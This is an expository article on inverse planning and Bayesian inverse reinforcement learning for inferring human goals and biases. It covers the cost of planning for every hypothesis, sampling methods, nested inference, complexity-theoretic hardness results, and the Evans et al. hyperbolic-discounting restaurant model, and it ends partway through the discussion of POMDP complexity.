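# The computational cost of inverse planning and its effect on modeling human biases

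## Inferring what people want from a model of how they plan

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals, beliefs and biases from its actions. It relies on a planner, an algorithm that takes a model of the world and a set of goals and returns what an agent with those goals would do. An observer runs the planner with different goals, beliefs and biases and checks which best explain the agent's actions. Cognitive scientists developed the method in the 2000s to explain how people interpret one another's behavior. Around 2015, some AI safety researchers adopted it in the hope that a machine could learn human values by watching people, provided that its model of a person included the person's biases.

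Inverse planning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from behavior. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat the two as one approach with different names in different fields. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) distinguishes them because inverse planning also models the thinking that leads from a reward to a choice. This distinction matters here because biases are part of that thinking.

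### Planning in a small maze

Suppose a three-by-three maze has a wall filling its middle square, so the eight open squares form a ring. A person stands in the middle of the bottom row and can step left or right. There is a bakery in the top left corner and a library in the top right.

Each open square is a state, and each step is an action. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the person reaches the goal, so a sensible person takes the shortest path. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal decision problem in which the agent always observes its current state. In this maze, a step always leads where the person intends.

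A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. An agent needs a policy rather than a single route because chance can push it off the route, as lecture slides from the University of Illinois explain. An observer also needs the whole policy, because real people stray from any single route.

Planning means finding a good policy, and the standard textbook algorithm for it is value iteration. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onward if it acts as well as possible. Czech Technical University's *Tutorial on Value-Iteration Algorithm* (2020) gives the equation that the values must satisfy, here without the optional discount on later rewards:

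V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R is the reward for that step. Because V appears on both sides, the algorithm starts from a guess, say zero everywhere, and applies the equation to every state over and over until the numbers settle. Suppose the goal is the bakery. After one sweep the seven other squares stand at −1. After two, the squares next to the bakery are still at −1 and the other five have dropped to −2. Four sweeps produce the final values, and a fifth changes nothing:

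| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (bakery) | −1 | −2 (library) |
| −1 | wall | −3 |
| −2 | −3 (start) | −4 |

The left route from the start takes three steps and the right route takes five, so the best policy begins with a step to the left.

### From actions back to goals

Now suppose the observer does not know where the person is going and sees only the step to the left. Bayes' rule tells the observer how to revise an opinion in the light of that step:

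P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) P(hypothesis)

A hypothesis assigns a value to everything unknown about the agent. In the maze it is either "bakery" or "library", but in richer models it covers the agent's utilities, beliefs, type of bias and level of noise. P(hypothesis) is the prior, which is how probable the observer considers the hypothesis before seeing the agent act. P(actions | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent matching the hypothesis would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

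The likelihood is the term that requires a planner. To calculate how probable a step to the left is for someone who wants the library, the observer has to work out how that person would plan a route there. The values in the table above hold only for the bakery, so the observer must run value iteration again with the library as the goal, and again for any third destination.

A planner that returned only the single best action would make a poor likelihood. It would give every other action a probability of zero, and one misstep by the person would rule out the true goal for good. Most work in this area therefore assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their expected value:

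P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The number β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Errors under this rule are random, but the more reward an error loses, the rarer it is. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) describes the rule as a "soft" principle of rationality, in which β controls how much the agent departs from the rational path for reasons the model doesn't explain.

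With β = 1, a person bound for the bakery steps left with probability 0.88, and a person bound for the library does so with probability 0.12. If the observer began with no opinion either way, the bakery now has a probability of 0.88. Say the person then walks up the left side. Someone bound for the bakery would do that with probability 0.88 again. Someone bound for the library would be indifferent, since the bottom left corner is four steps from the library in either direction, so the probability is 0.5. The likelihood of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which comes to 0.78 for the bakery and 0.06 for the library, and the bakery rises to 0.93. The choice of β matters a good deal: at β = 2 the first step alone would have brought the bakery to 0.98. (These figures use the values of a perfect planner. Baker and colleagues, like Evans and colleagues, compute values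 for an agent that will go on making errors, which changes the numbers but leaves the procedure as it is.)

### Testing the method against human judgment

The experiments that established inverse planning as a theory of human inference used mazes only somewhat larger than this one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a dot moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, and told them that the dot was an intelligent alien. The alien could stay put or move to any of the eight adjacent squares. Staying put or moving straight cost 1, and moving diagonally cost √2. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way.

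In the first experiment, the animation paused partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point along it. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete trips to a single marked goal and then predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

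Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with three versions of inverse planning that used the same kind of planner but defined goals differently. The fixed-goal model assumed one destination throughout. The changing-goal model allowed the alien to switch destinations with a small probability after each step. The subgoal model allowed one stop along the way, at any square in the maze. They also tested a heuristic that used only the latest move and favored whatever object the alien had just moved toward. The correlations with people's judgments were as follows.

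| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best inverse planning model in each column comes very close to people's judgments, though no single model is best in all three. The heuristic also does well, because planning adds little on most paths. When the alien heads straight for one goal, all the models give much the same answer. Planning matters when the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier ones are not. In some trials the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it and then made a move that fitted A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equally.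 A model with a planner matches the participants here because it can compute what the alien would have done if it had wanted something else.

The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind or an errand, so it could explain a detour only as noise. In the first experiment it matched people best at β = 0.5, which describes a very erratic alien, whereas the changing-goal model did best at β = 2. In the third experiment it kept predicting the direct route no matter how often the alien had made the same detour. A model that leaves out the real cause of a behavior has to treat the behavior as noise, so it learns nothing from the pattern.

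These experiments measured agreement with human observers. They could not test whether the method recovers what an agent really wants, because the experimenters drew the paths and the aliens had no actual desires. Agreement is the right test for a theory of how people interpret one another, but it is weaker evidence for a method of learning human values, because people misread one another too.

Baker and colleagues also wrote that inverse planning is "significantly more difficult than forward planning". Many different states of mind fit the same few actions, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge and must search a space of explanations that may be very large. Even in their mazes, allowing one subgoal at any square raised the number of hypotheses from three to more than four hundred. They also assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, partly because this made the model much simpler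 to compute. An agent with limited sight has to plan from its beliefs about where things are. Formally, this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and Baker and colleagues noted that optimal planning in POMDPs is computationally intractable.

### Why biases had to go into the model

Evans and colleagues used the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette to show what goes wrong when a model treats every human error as random. A Boltzmann-rational agent that preferred not to smoke would slip now and then, but not every day for years. Under such a model, the daily habit is therefore strong evidence that the person wants to smoke, and further observation strengthens this mistaken conclusion. The model may predict the next cigarette well and still be wrong about what the person values, and a machine that tried to serve the inferred values would keep supplying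 cigarettes. Evans and colleagues proposed putting systematic errors into the planner, so that "wants to quit but gives too much weight to the next few minutes" becomes an alternative to "wants to smoke". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that if an AI system is to make better decisions than the people it learns from, it needs an error model to distinguish the behavior it should keep from the mistakes it should discard. For this reason, he considered the error model "the main affair".

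The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, a summary of a $227,212 grant to Owain Evans at Oxford, describes an ambitious early plan to test the approach on real-world data and investigate whether an AI could learn "the entirety of human values" this way. It also notes that optimal planning is intractable in complex environments and that people use rough approximations instead, and gives this as a reason to model human error. The intractability is also a problem for the observer, who has to run a planner for every hypothesis about the person.

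Evans and colleagues modeled agents choosing among restaurants in a small gridworld, and they named more realistic domains as a priority for further work. Few such domains followed. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, quotes Evans as saying that one result of the project was "realizing that this is very difficult". *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports that standard approaches still assume people act optimally, or nearly so. By then, value learning had largely moved to other methods, such as training on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs, which need no planner.

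The amount of computation that planning requires may explain why this work mostly stayed in toy tasks, but there is reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation. Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and judged that finding out what the person wants would still be a wide open problem. If that is right, faster planners alone would not have made the approach succeed.

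## The cost of solving a planning problem for every hypothesis

In the three-by-three maze, the observer ran value iteration twice, once with the bakery as the goal and once with the library, and each run took a few dozen additions. Larger problems need far more, and multiplication gives a good estimate of how many.

### Counting the operations

To update the value of one state, value iteration considers every action available there and, for each action, every state it could lead to. Write |S| for the number of states, |A| for the number of actions and B for the number of possible successor states per action. One sweep then takes |S| × |A| × B operations, where an operation means looking up one successor's value, weighting it by its probability and adding it to a sum. If the values settle after K sweeps and the observer has H hypotheses to score, the whole inference costs

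H × K × |S| × |A| × B

A grid of 14 by 14 squares has 196 states. The agent has 5 actions, and each has 3 possible successors because the agent sometimes slips to one side or the other. A sweep therefore takes 2,940 operations, and 50 sweeps take 147,000, or about 0.15 milliseconds at a billion operations per second. If the observer is unsure of five things about the agent, such as three utilities, a discount rate and a noise level, and tries ten values of each, there are 100,000 hypotheses. Solving the planning problem for all of them takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 15 seconds at the same speed.

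Fifty sweeps is a modest number for this grid, because each sweep carries the effect of a reward one step further and opposite corners are 26 steps apart. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, each sweep shrinks the remaining error to at most 0.9 of what it was, so 50 sweeps leave at most about half a percent of the original error. More farsighted agents take more computation to interpret, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the same guarantee requires more than 500 sweeps.

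The formula does not include the number of observed actions because a policy covers every state, so the observer can score a path by looking up one probability per step. Watching someone for a month in the same grid takes hardly more computation than watching for an afternoon, though a new grid requires a new round of planning. Considering more values of the noise level β can also add almost no computation. If the observer uses the values of a perfect planner, one planning run works for every β, but if the agent allows for its own future errors when it plans, each β needs its own run. Since the hypotheses do not depend on one another, dividing them among many processors shortens the running time, although the total computation stays the same.

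The number of states is the bigger problem. Suppose the grid is a shop and the person is collecting ten items, each either on the shelf or in the basket. The best next step depends on what the person still needs, so a state has to record the person's square and the status of all ten items. This multiplies the 196 states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the number of operations rises by the same factor to 1.5 × 10¹³, which takes about four hours. Twenty items require 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, which takes roughly half a year, even though the shop is the same size and a human onlooker would hardly find the shopper harder to understand.

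The number of hypotheses, H, grows in the same way, since a sixth unknown with ten values multiplies H by ten. Biases and false beliefs add unknowns of this kind, and false beliefs also enlarge the planning problem.

### Sampling rewards instead of listing them

An observer with a short list of goals can check each one. Without a list, each of the 196 squares might have its own reward, and even if every reward had only two possible levels, there would be 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, about 10⁵⁹. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaces the list with a random walk over hypotheses, each of which is a set of N rewards, one per state. The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule applied to the values of a perfect planner. The walk uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one hypothesis to a nearby one so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to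 its posterior probability. Each move requires only the ratio of two probabilities, so the method doesn't need to sum over all 10⁵⁹ combinations.

A move does require a planner, since it needs the likelihood of a new set of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir designed their algorithm, PolicyWalk, to keep this expense down:

1. Pick a random set of rewards and find the optimal policy for it with policy iteration, a planning algorithm that alternates between computing the values of a policy and improving the policy.
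2. Propose a neighboring set of rewards, in which one state's reward is slightly higher or lower.
3. Compute the values of the current policy under the proposed rewards.
4. If some other action now beats the policy's own choice in any state, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy. Otherwise keep the policy.
5. Accept the proposed rewards with probability min(1, r), where r is their posterior probability divided by that of the current rewards. Go back to step 2.

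The average of all the rewards visited is the estimate. Step 3 is cheap because the values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards:

V = (I − γT)⁻¹ R

Here γ is the discount factor, T the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards. Once the inverse matrix is stored, checking whether the policy is still optimal takes about as much work as one sweep of value iteration. When the check fails, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and a few rounds of policy iteration find it. PolicyWalk therefore checks the policy at every proposed reward and repairs it where necessary, which takes much less computation than planning from scratch with fifty sweeps each time. It is still planner-in-the-loop inference, meaning that a planner must be available for each hypothesis. Unlike a list of hypotheses,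 the walk can't easily be divided among processors, because each step starts where the last one ended.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the walk comes within an error ε of the true posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. For the 14 by 14 grid, N² is about 38,000, far smaller than 10⁵⁹. However, the proof assumes that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir call this no real restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But it does change the likelihood, which multiplies the rewards by the agent's reliability (β in the notation used here). Dividing every reward by N is equivalent to dividing β by N, so the theorem covers agents whose choices become more random as the number of states grows. If the rewards keep their size, the bound in the proof grows exponentially with N. The walk may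 still be fast in practice, but the proof does not guarantee this for a large problem and a competent agent.

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of imperfect agent. One learned its policy by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum. The other maximized its reward over a fixed number of coming steps, slightly fewer than the problem called for. This was an early case of inference about a systematically shortsighted agent. PolicyWalk recovered both the rewards and the policies more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. Ramachandran and Amir also ran experiments on adventure games, in which a state combines the player's position with facts such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. With ten such yes-or-no facts, a game has 1,024 states before counting positions, about as many as the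 largest random MDPs they tested.

Five years later, Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, wrote that the algorithm's inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes". They traced much of the waste to states that the agent never goes near. Changing the reward of such a state barely affects the probability of the observed actions, so the sampler accepts nearly every change and its estimate of that reward never settles. The computation spent on finding a new plan for each of these changes is wasted.

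Michini and How's remedy is to choose which reward to change according to relevance. A kernel function, which measures how similar two states are, gives a high score to states that resemble the ones the agent visited. The sampler mostly adjusts the rewards of those states and leaves the others at their most probable value under the prior. Michini and How also added a cooling schedule, which raises the acceptance ratio r to a power that increases over time. In a test on a 15-by-15 grid divided by walls into five rooms, this power started at 25. A hypothesis 10% less probable than the current one would normally have a 90% chance of acceptance, but at a power of 25 the chance falls to about 7%.

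The observer in this test had 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, all from the same starting square. The original sampler needed about 600 iterations to converge. Cooling made it roughly three times as fast, and cooling together with the relevance kernel made it roughly ten times as fast. The original's final reward function disagreed with about 500 of the 5,000 observed actions, and the modified version's disagreed with about half as many. A narrower kernel converged sooner than a wide one but to a worse fit.

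All of this reduces H, the number of hypotheses that the sampler visits, but each visit still takes about as much computation as before. A heavily cooled sampler also concentrates on the peak of the posterior instead of describing the whole distribution. The peak may be enough to predict a route. In the smoker example, however, it matters whether a second explanation fits nearly as well as the best one, and a cooled sampler may never show that second explanation.

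A more recent method, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does reduce the computation for each visit by taking its random walk through the values instead of the rewards. Computing values from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from values takes a single pass through the Bellman equation, which value iteration applies repeatedly. In the small maze, for instance, the penalty for a step can be found by subtracting neighboring entries in the finished table of values. This simplifies the computation enough that the sampler can also use gradients, which give the direction in which the posterior probability rises. The method scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and also works on continuous ones. The shortcut depends on the Bellman equation, though. A planner with a built-in bias may compute its values in some other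 way, and then there may be no equally quick way to recover the rewards from them.

### Inference inside inference

Many researchers write models of this kind as probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code that contains random choices and statements about observed data. A general-purpose inference engine then computes which random choices are probable given the data. A researcher can write the agent's planning as one inference problem ("which action would lead to a good outcome?") and nest it inside another ("which goal would make the agent choose this action?").

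*Social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook, introduces nested inference with the example of a factory. A machine makes widgets of varying quality, and a tester passes only those above some tolerance. To infer the tolerance from the widgets that pass, an observer has to infer, for each possible tolerance, what the passing widgets would look like. Goal inference has the same structure, with the agent's planning in place of the tester.

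The easiest way to write the inner part is as a recursive function, but running it as written takes an impractical amount of computation. To choose an action, the agent considers each action and each state it might lead to, and works out what it would do there. That requires the same process again from each of those states, and so on until the end of the horizon. With 5 actions and 3 possible next states for each, there are 15 branches at each level, so planning 10 steps ahead takes 15¹⁰ calls, or about 580 billion, and each extra step multiplies the total by 15.

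Almost all of those calls are repeats. The 14 by 14 grid has only 196 positions, and there are 10 possible numbers of steps remaining, so the function can receive at most 1,960 different inputs. Caching stores the result for each input the first time it is computed and looks it up afterward, which reduces the work to 1,960 × 15 = 29,400 operations, about twenty million times fewer. This equals ten sweeps of value iteration at 2,940 operations each, because a cached recursion and value iteration do the same sums in a different order. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) extends the principle from planning to exact inference in probabilistic programs generally.

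Caching removes only the exponential growth that comes from the planning horizon. The ten shopping items still multiply the number of distinct questions by 1,024, and the stored answers hold for only one hypothesis. If the agent's state includes a continuous quantity, such as a degree of belief, the same question may never recur.

When there are too many states to enumerate, the observer can estimate the inner part by simulation. It draws N hypotheses, simulates M outcomes of the agent's options under each, and averages. Statisticians call this nested Monte Carlo. Unlike ordinary sampling, it has an error that drawing more hypotheses does not remove. Suppose a person chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 4 or 0 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 2 on average, so with β = 1 a Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 0.88. An observer who estimates the gamble's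 worth from a single simulated outcome will get 4 half the time and 0 the other half, and will put the probability at 0.98 or 0.50. These average 0.74, and repeating the estimate a million times does not bring the average closer to 0.88. Using more simulated outcomes per estimate does, giving 0.84 with four and 0.879 with a hundred. The error arises because the Boltzmann rule is nonlinear, so averaging the probabilities it gives for noisy estimates is different from applying it to the gamble's average worth.

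Using too few simulations can distort measurements of human bias. In the example, an observer using one simulation per estimate could never predict a probability above 0.75 that the person gambles, whatever value of β it tried. If the person gambles 88% of the time, the observer may mistakenly attribute the difference to a taste for risk instead of its own lack of samples.

Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out how fast such estimates improve. For ordinary sampling, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of samples. With D levels of nesting and smooth functions at each level, the best achievable rate for their method is

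O(1 / T^(2/(D+2)))

To reach this rate, the number of outer samples has to grow as the square of the number at each inner level. An observer who increases the samples at all levels equally gets only O(1 / T^(1/(D+1))). The following table shows how many times more total samples each rate requires to make the typical error ten times smaller.

| Levels of nesting | Best division of samples | All levels increased equally |
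|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

An observer who samples one agent's plans is at level 1. If that agent is itself guessing what someone else will do, the observer is at level 2. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, gives the example of a poker player considering a bluff, who has to simulate the response of an opponent who is trying to infer her hand. Rainforth also found that existing probabilistic programming systems in effect held the number of inner samples fixed, so their answers to such problems converged to the wrong value however long they ran. His proposed fix refines the inner estimates as the run goes on, without revisiting earlier samples.

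Rainforth and colleagues show that the penalty disappears and the ordinary 1/T rate returns if the outer calculation depends linearly on the inner estimate, or if the outer variable has finitely many possible values. An observer with a finite list of goals meets the second condition, because it can treat each goal as a separate estimation problem and keep refining every estimate. The total computation is then the number of hypotheses times the computation needed to estimate one plan well, which is the original formula with simulation in place of sweeps.

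Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, avoid the penalty by changing the calculation. In their system, a chaser looks for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines routes for the runner, who in turn imagines routes for a simpler chaser and tries to stay out of sight. A path planner generates every route. The program applies the exponential to each imagined outcome separately, rather than to their average, and keeps each imagined route as a weighted sample. The bias in the gamble example does not arise, because it comes from applying a curve to an average.

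The program still has to run the path planner for every plan and route. At each time step, it draws K plans for the chaser and, for each plan, L runner routes, each with an imagined chaser route. That takes K × (1 + 2L) planner calls. With 50 plans and 20 runner routes per plan, the planner would run 2,050 times per time step.

### When goal inference is hard in principle

Faster code or a better sampler might reduce all these figures. Complexity theory helps establish the limits of such improvements, because it is the study of how the work must grow with the size of a problem, whatever the algorithm. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody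 has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

In his master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel (2010) applied this theory to the models of Baker and colleagues. He represented each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every variable is a node and arrows show direct dependencies between variables. The values of the states and actions are known, and the task is to find the most probable values for the goals.

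The difficulty of this task depends heavily on the network's treewidth, which measures how far its connections are from forming a tree. A low treewidth means an algorithm can work through the network a few variables at a time. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, by Kwisthout and van Rooij, gives the running time of exact algorithms as O(cʷ · n), where n is the number of variables, c is the largest number of values a variable can take, and w is the treewidth. Blokpoel found a treewidth of at most 3 for the fixed-goal model, 4 for the changing-goal model and 5 for the subgoal model. (The supplementary material to a conference paper of the same title by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010) lists 4, 5 and 6, apparently because it doesn't subtract one, as the definition requires.) These numbers stay the same however long the path is, so all three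 models are tractable.

Blokpoel thought the models were tractable partly because they were limited. None of them lets an agent pursue several independent goals at once, as people routinely do. In his example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and settle on a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He might have had other goals, such as finding out how many bars were left or pretending not to have heard her ask him to tidy his room. With k yes-or-no goals, there are 2ᵏ combinations.

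Blokpoel proves that inferring multiple goals is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that can do it quickly by skipping most of the combinations. The proof uses 3SAT, a problem already known to be NP-hard. A 3SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false", each with at most three variables, and asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Blokpoel translates each variable into a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each clause into an observed action, which has probability 1 if the agent's goals satisfy the clause and 0 if they do not. A set of goals that explains all the actions is then a solution to the puzzle, so a fast method for inferring multiple goals would also solve 3SAT quickly.

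The result concerns the worst case, and the agent in the proof does not behave like a real person. Blokpoel then used the theory of fixed-parameter tractability to study which features of everyday situations might make the problem easier. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows explosively only with some particular quantity, so large inputs are manageable as long as that quantity is small.

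Several plausible restrictions do not make the problem easier. Limiting the number of values that states, actions or goals can take makes no difference, because the proof uses only two values per variable. Having many observations does not help either, because the puzzle can be padded with uninformative actions. Blokpoel also ruled out having few observations, because a single action could encode the whole puzzle. That argument works only if the action's probability can be written compactly, since a full table would have 2ᵏ rows.

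Inference is tractable if the agent has only a few goals at once, because the treewidth stays low, or if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. The second condition helps because the probabilities of competing explanations sum to 1. If the best explanation has a probability of 0.6, an algorithm can drop any partial explanation that falls below 0.6, and it never has more than one left to follow. To test whether people rely on these conditions, Blokpoel proposed checking whether they become slow or inaccurate when an agent has many goals and its actions are ambiguous. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) continued this line of work.

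Nesting affects exact reasoning differently from sampling. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) analyzed reasoning about beliefs about beliefs in a logical model without probabilities. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, a class computer scientists believe is harder than NP, and that limiting the depth of the nesting ("you believe that I believe that you believe") would not make it tractable. In nested Monte Carlo, by contrast, each additional level raises the number of samples needed. An observer who avoids reasoning about reasoning therefore needs fewer samples, but the problem may still be hard.

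Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that most forms of approximate Bayesian inference, if not all, are also intractable in the general case. This weakens the common reply to hardness results that people and machines need only approximate answers. Kwisthout and van Rooij add that "approximate" can mean several things. An explanation can be almost as probable as the best one but quite different in content, or similar in content but far less probable. An explanation of nearly equal probability is usually good enough for predicting behavior, but it may be disastrous for learning values, as it would be for the smoker.

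Blokpoel's analysis also assumes that all the network's probabilities are known, including the probability of each action given the state and the goals. In inverse planning, a planner has to compute those action probabilities first, and finding the best combination of goals adds to that computation. The planning is required even in cases that the theory classes as tractable.

Suppose the shopper on the 14 by 14 grid may or may not want each of the ten items. There are 1,024 possible sets of wants, and each needs a planning run over 1,024 times as many states as the bare grid. The total is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations, a million times as many as a single run on the bare grid. Limiting the number of goals reduces both the number of sets and the number of states. Having one highly probable explanation helps much less, because there is little basis for dropping partial explanations. The best route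 to one item depends on whether the shopper also wants the others, so a planner cannot compute the probability of even a single step until every want has a value.

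## Biases written by hand and enumerated on a grid

Each bias in the model of an agent adds at least one unknown to every hypothesis. Evans and colleagues modeled two kinds of systematic error: false beliefs about the world and impatience that leads people to abandon their plans. They wrote each error into the planner by hand, then computed which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explained a short walk through a neighborhood.

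### Two walks to lunch

The people in the model are looking for somewhere to eat. Evans and Stuhlmüller later wrote an online book with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which includes a map of the neighborhood with 20 squares where a person can stand. A donut chain has two branches. From the starting point, Donut South is four steps away and Donut North is five. A vegetarian cafe is seven steps away by a route that passes the door of Donut North, or nine by a route that avoids it and passes a noodle shop.

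Alice sets off along the short route to the cafe but stops at Donut North. Beth eats at the cafe but takes a route two steps longer than necessary. A perfect planner would take neither walk. If Alice wanted a donut, Donut South was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. A model that allows only random errors must treat both walks as noise.

Evans and colleagues explain them with hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience in psychology and economics. The agent multiplies the utility of an outcome d time steps away by

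1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how strongly it discounts the future. With k = 1 and time measured in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. A month ahead, the preference is the other way round: $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23, and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44. The person plans to wait for the larger sum and changes their mind when day 30 arrives. An exponential discounter, who applies the same factor for every extra day, never switches in this way, because the ratio between the values of two future payments stays the same as they approach.

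An agent's plan depends on both its discount curve and what it expects its future self to do. A Naive agent assumes that its future self will rank the options as it does now, while a Sophisticated agent knows that its future self will be impatient too and plans around that.

In the model, each restaurant has an immediate utility, which the agent receives on arrival, and a delayed utility, which it receives one step later. As an illustration, suppose a donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 afterward, and the cafe gives −10 on arrival and 20 afterward. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 10 and the donut nothing. With k = 1, and ignoring noise and the small cost of walking, the values change as Alice moves:

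| Alice's position | Donut North | Cafe by the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| One square before the door of Donut North | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| At the door of Donut North | 1.67 | 1.50 |

Alice is Naive. At the start the cafe is her best option, well ahead of Donut South at 0.33, so she takes the shortest route there. She expects to keep preferring the cafe, and she does until she reaches the door of Donut North.

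Beth has the same utilities and the same k, but she is Sophisticated. She predicts that the short route would end at Donut North, which is worth only 0.24 to her at the start. The longer route to the cafe is worth 0.82, so she takes it. If the longer route did not exist, she would go to Donut South and save a step.

### The effect of a bias on the planner

In the notation used so far, the agent's choice rule is still the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax, but the values now depend on the delay d:

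P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[Q(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A Naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), so it assumes its future self will discount the options by their delay from the present. A Sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how it will choose when it reaches s′. Both types set d to 0 when they act. When k = 0, delay has no effect and the agent is an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent.

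An ordinary planner with a deadline needs one value for each combination of state and number of steps remaining. Planning for a hyperbolic discounter takes more computation because it also needs a separate value for each delay. With a 50-step deadline, an ordinary planner makes 50 sweeps through the states, while a planner for Alice or Beth makes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275, about 25 times as many. The likelihood of a real action depends only on the values at d = 0, so the observer never uses most of the results directly, but the planner needs them to compute the values at d = 0.

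This increases computation moderately, because the number of sweeps grows with the square of the deadline but the number of states does not change. Modeling false beliefs takes more computation.

Suppose that the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. Her walk then has another explanation. She may have wanted noodles, gone to the shop, found it closed and carried on to the cafe. To consider this, the observer needs a planner for an agent that is unsure about the world. Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution p(s) over possible states, which it updates by Bayes' rule whenever it makes an observation o:

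p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s)

The planning problem is now a POMDP, and the planner needs a value for every combination of position and belief. In the restaurant example, the number of beliefs stays manageable because one look reveals whether a shop is open. For each uncertain shop, the agent still has its original belief, knows the shop is open, or knows it is closed. Two uncertain shops multiply the number of states by 9, and ten multiply it by 59,049.

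Most real observations are less conclusive. A queue outside a restaurant suggests that the food is good but doesn't prove it, and each such clue can give the agent a belief it has not held before. With 5 actions and 2 possible observations at each step, there are 10 billion possible histories after 10 steps, and each may lead to a different belief.

Results in complexity theory show that better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Planning in an ordinary MDP takes polynomial time. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as the nested reasoning about beliefs discussed earlier. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether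 some plan achieves a given expected reward.

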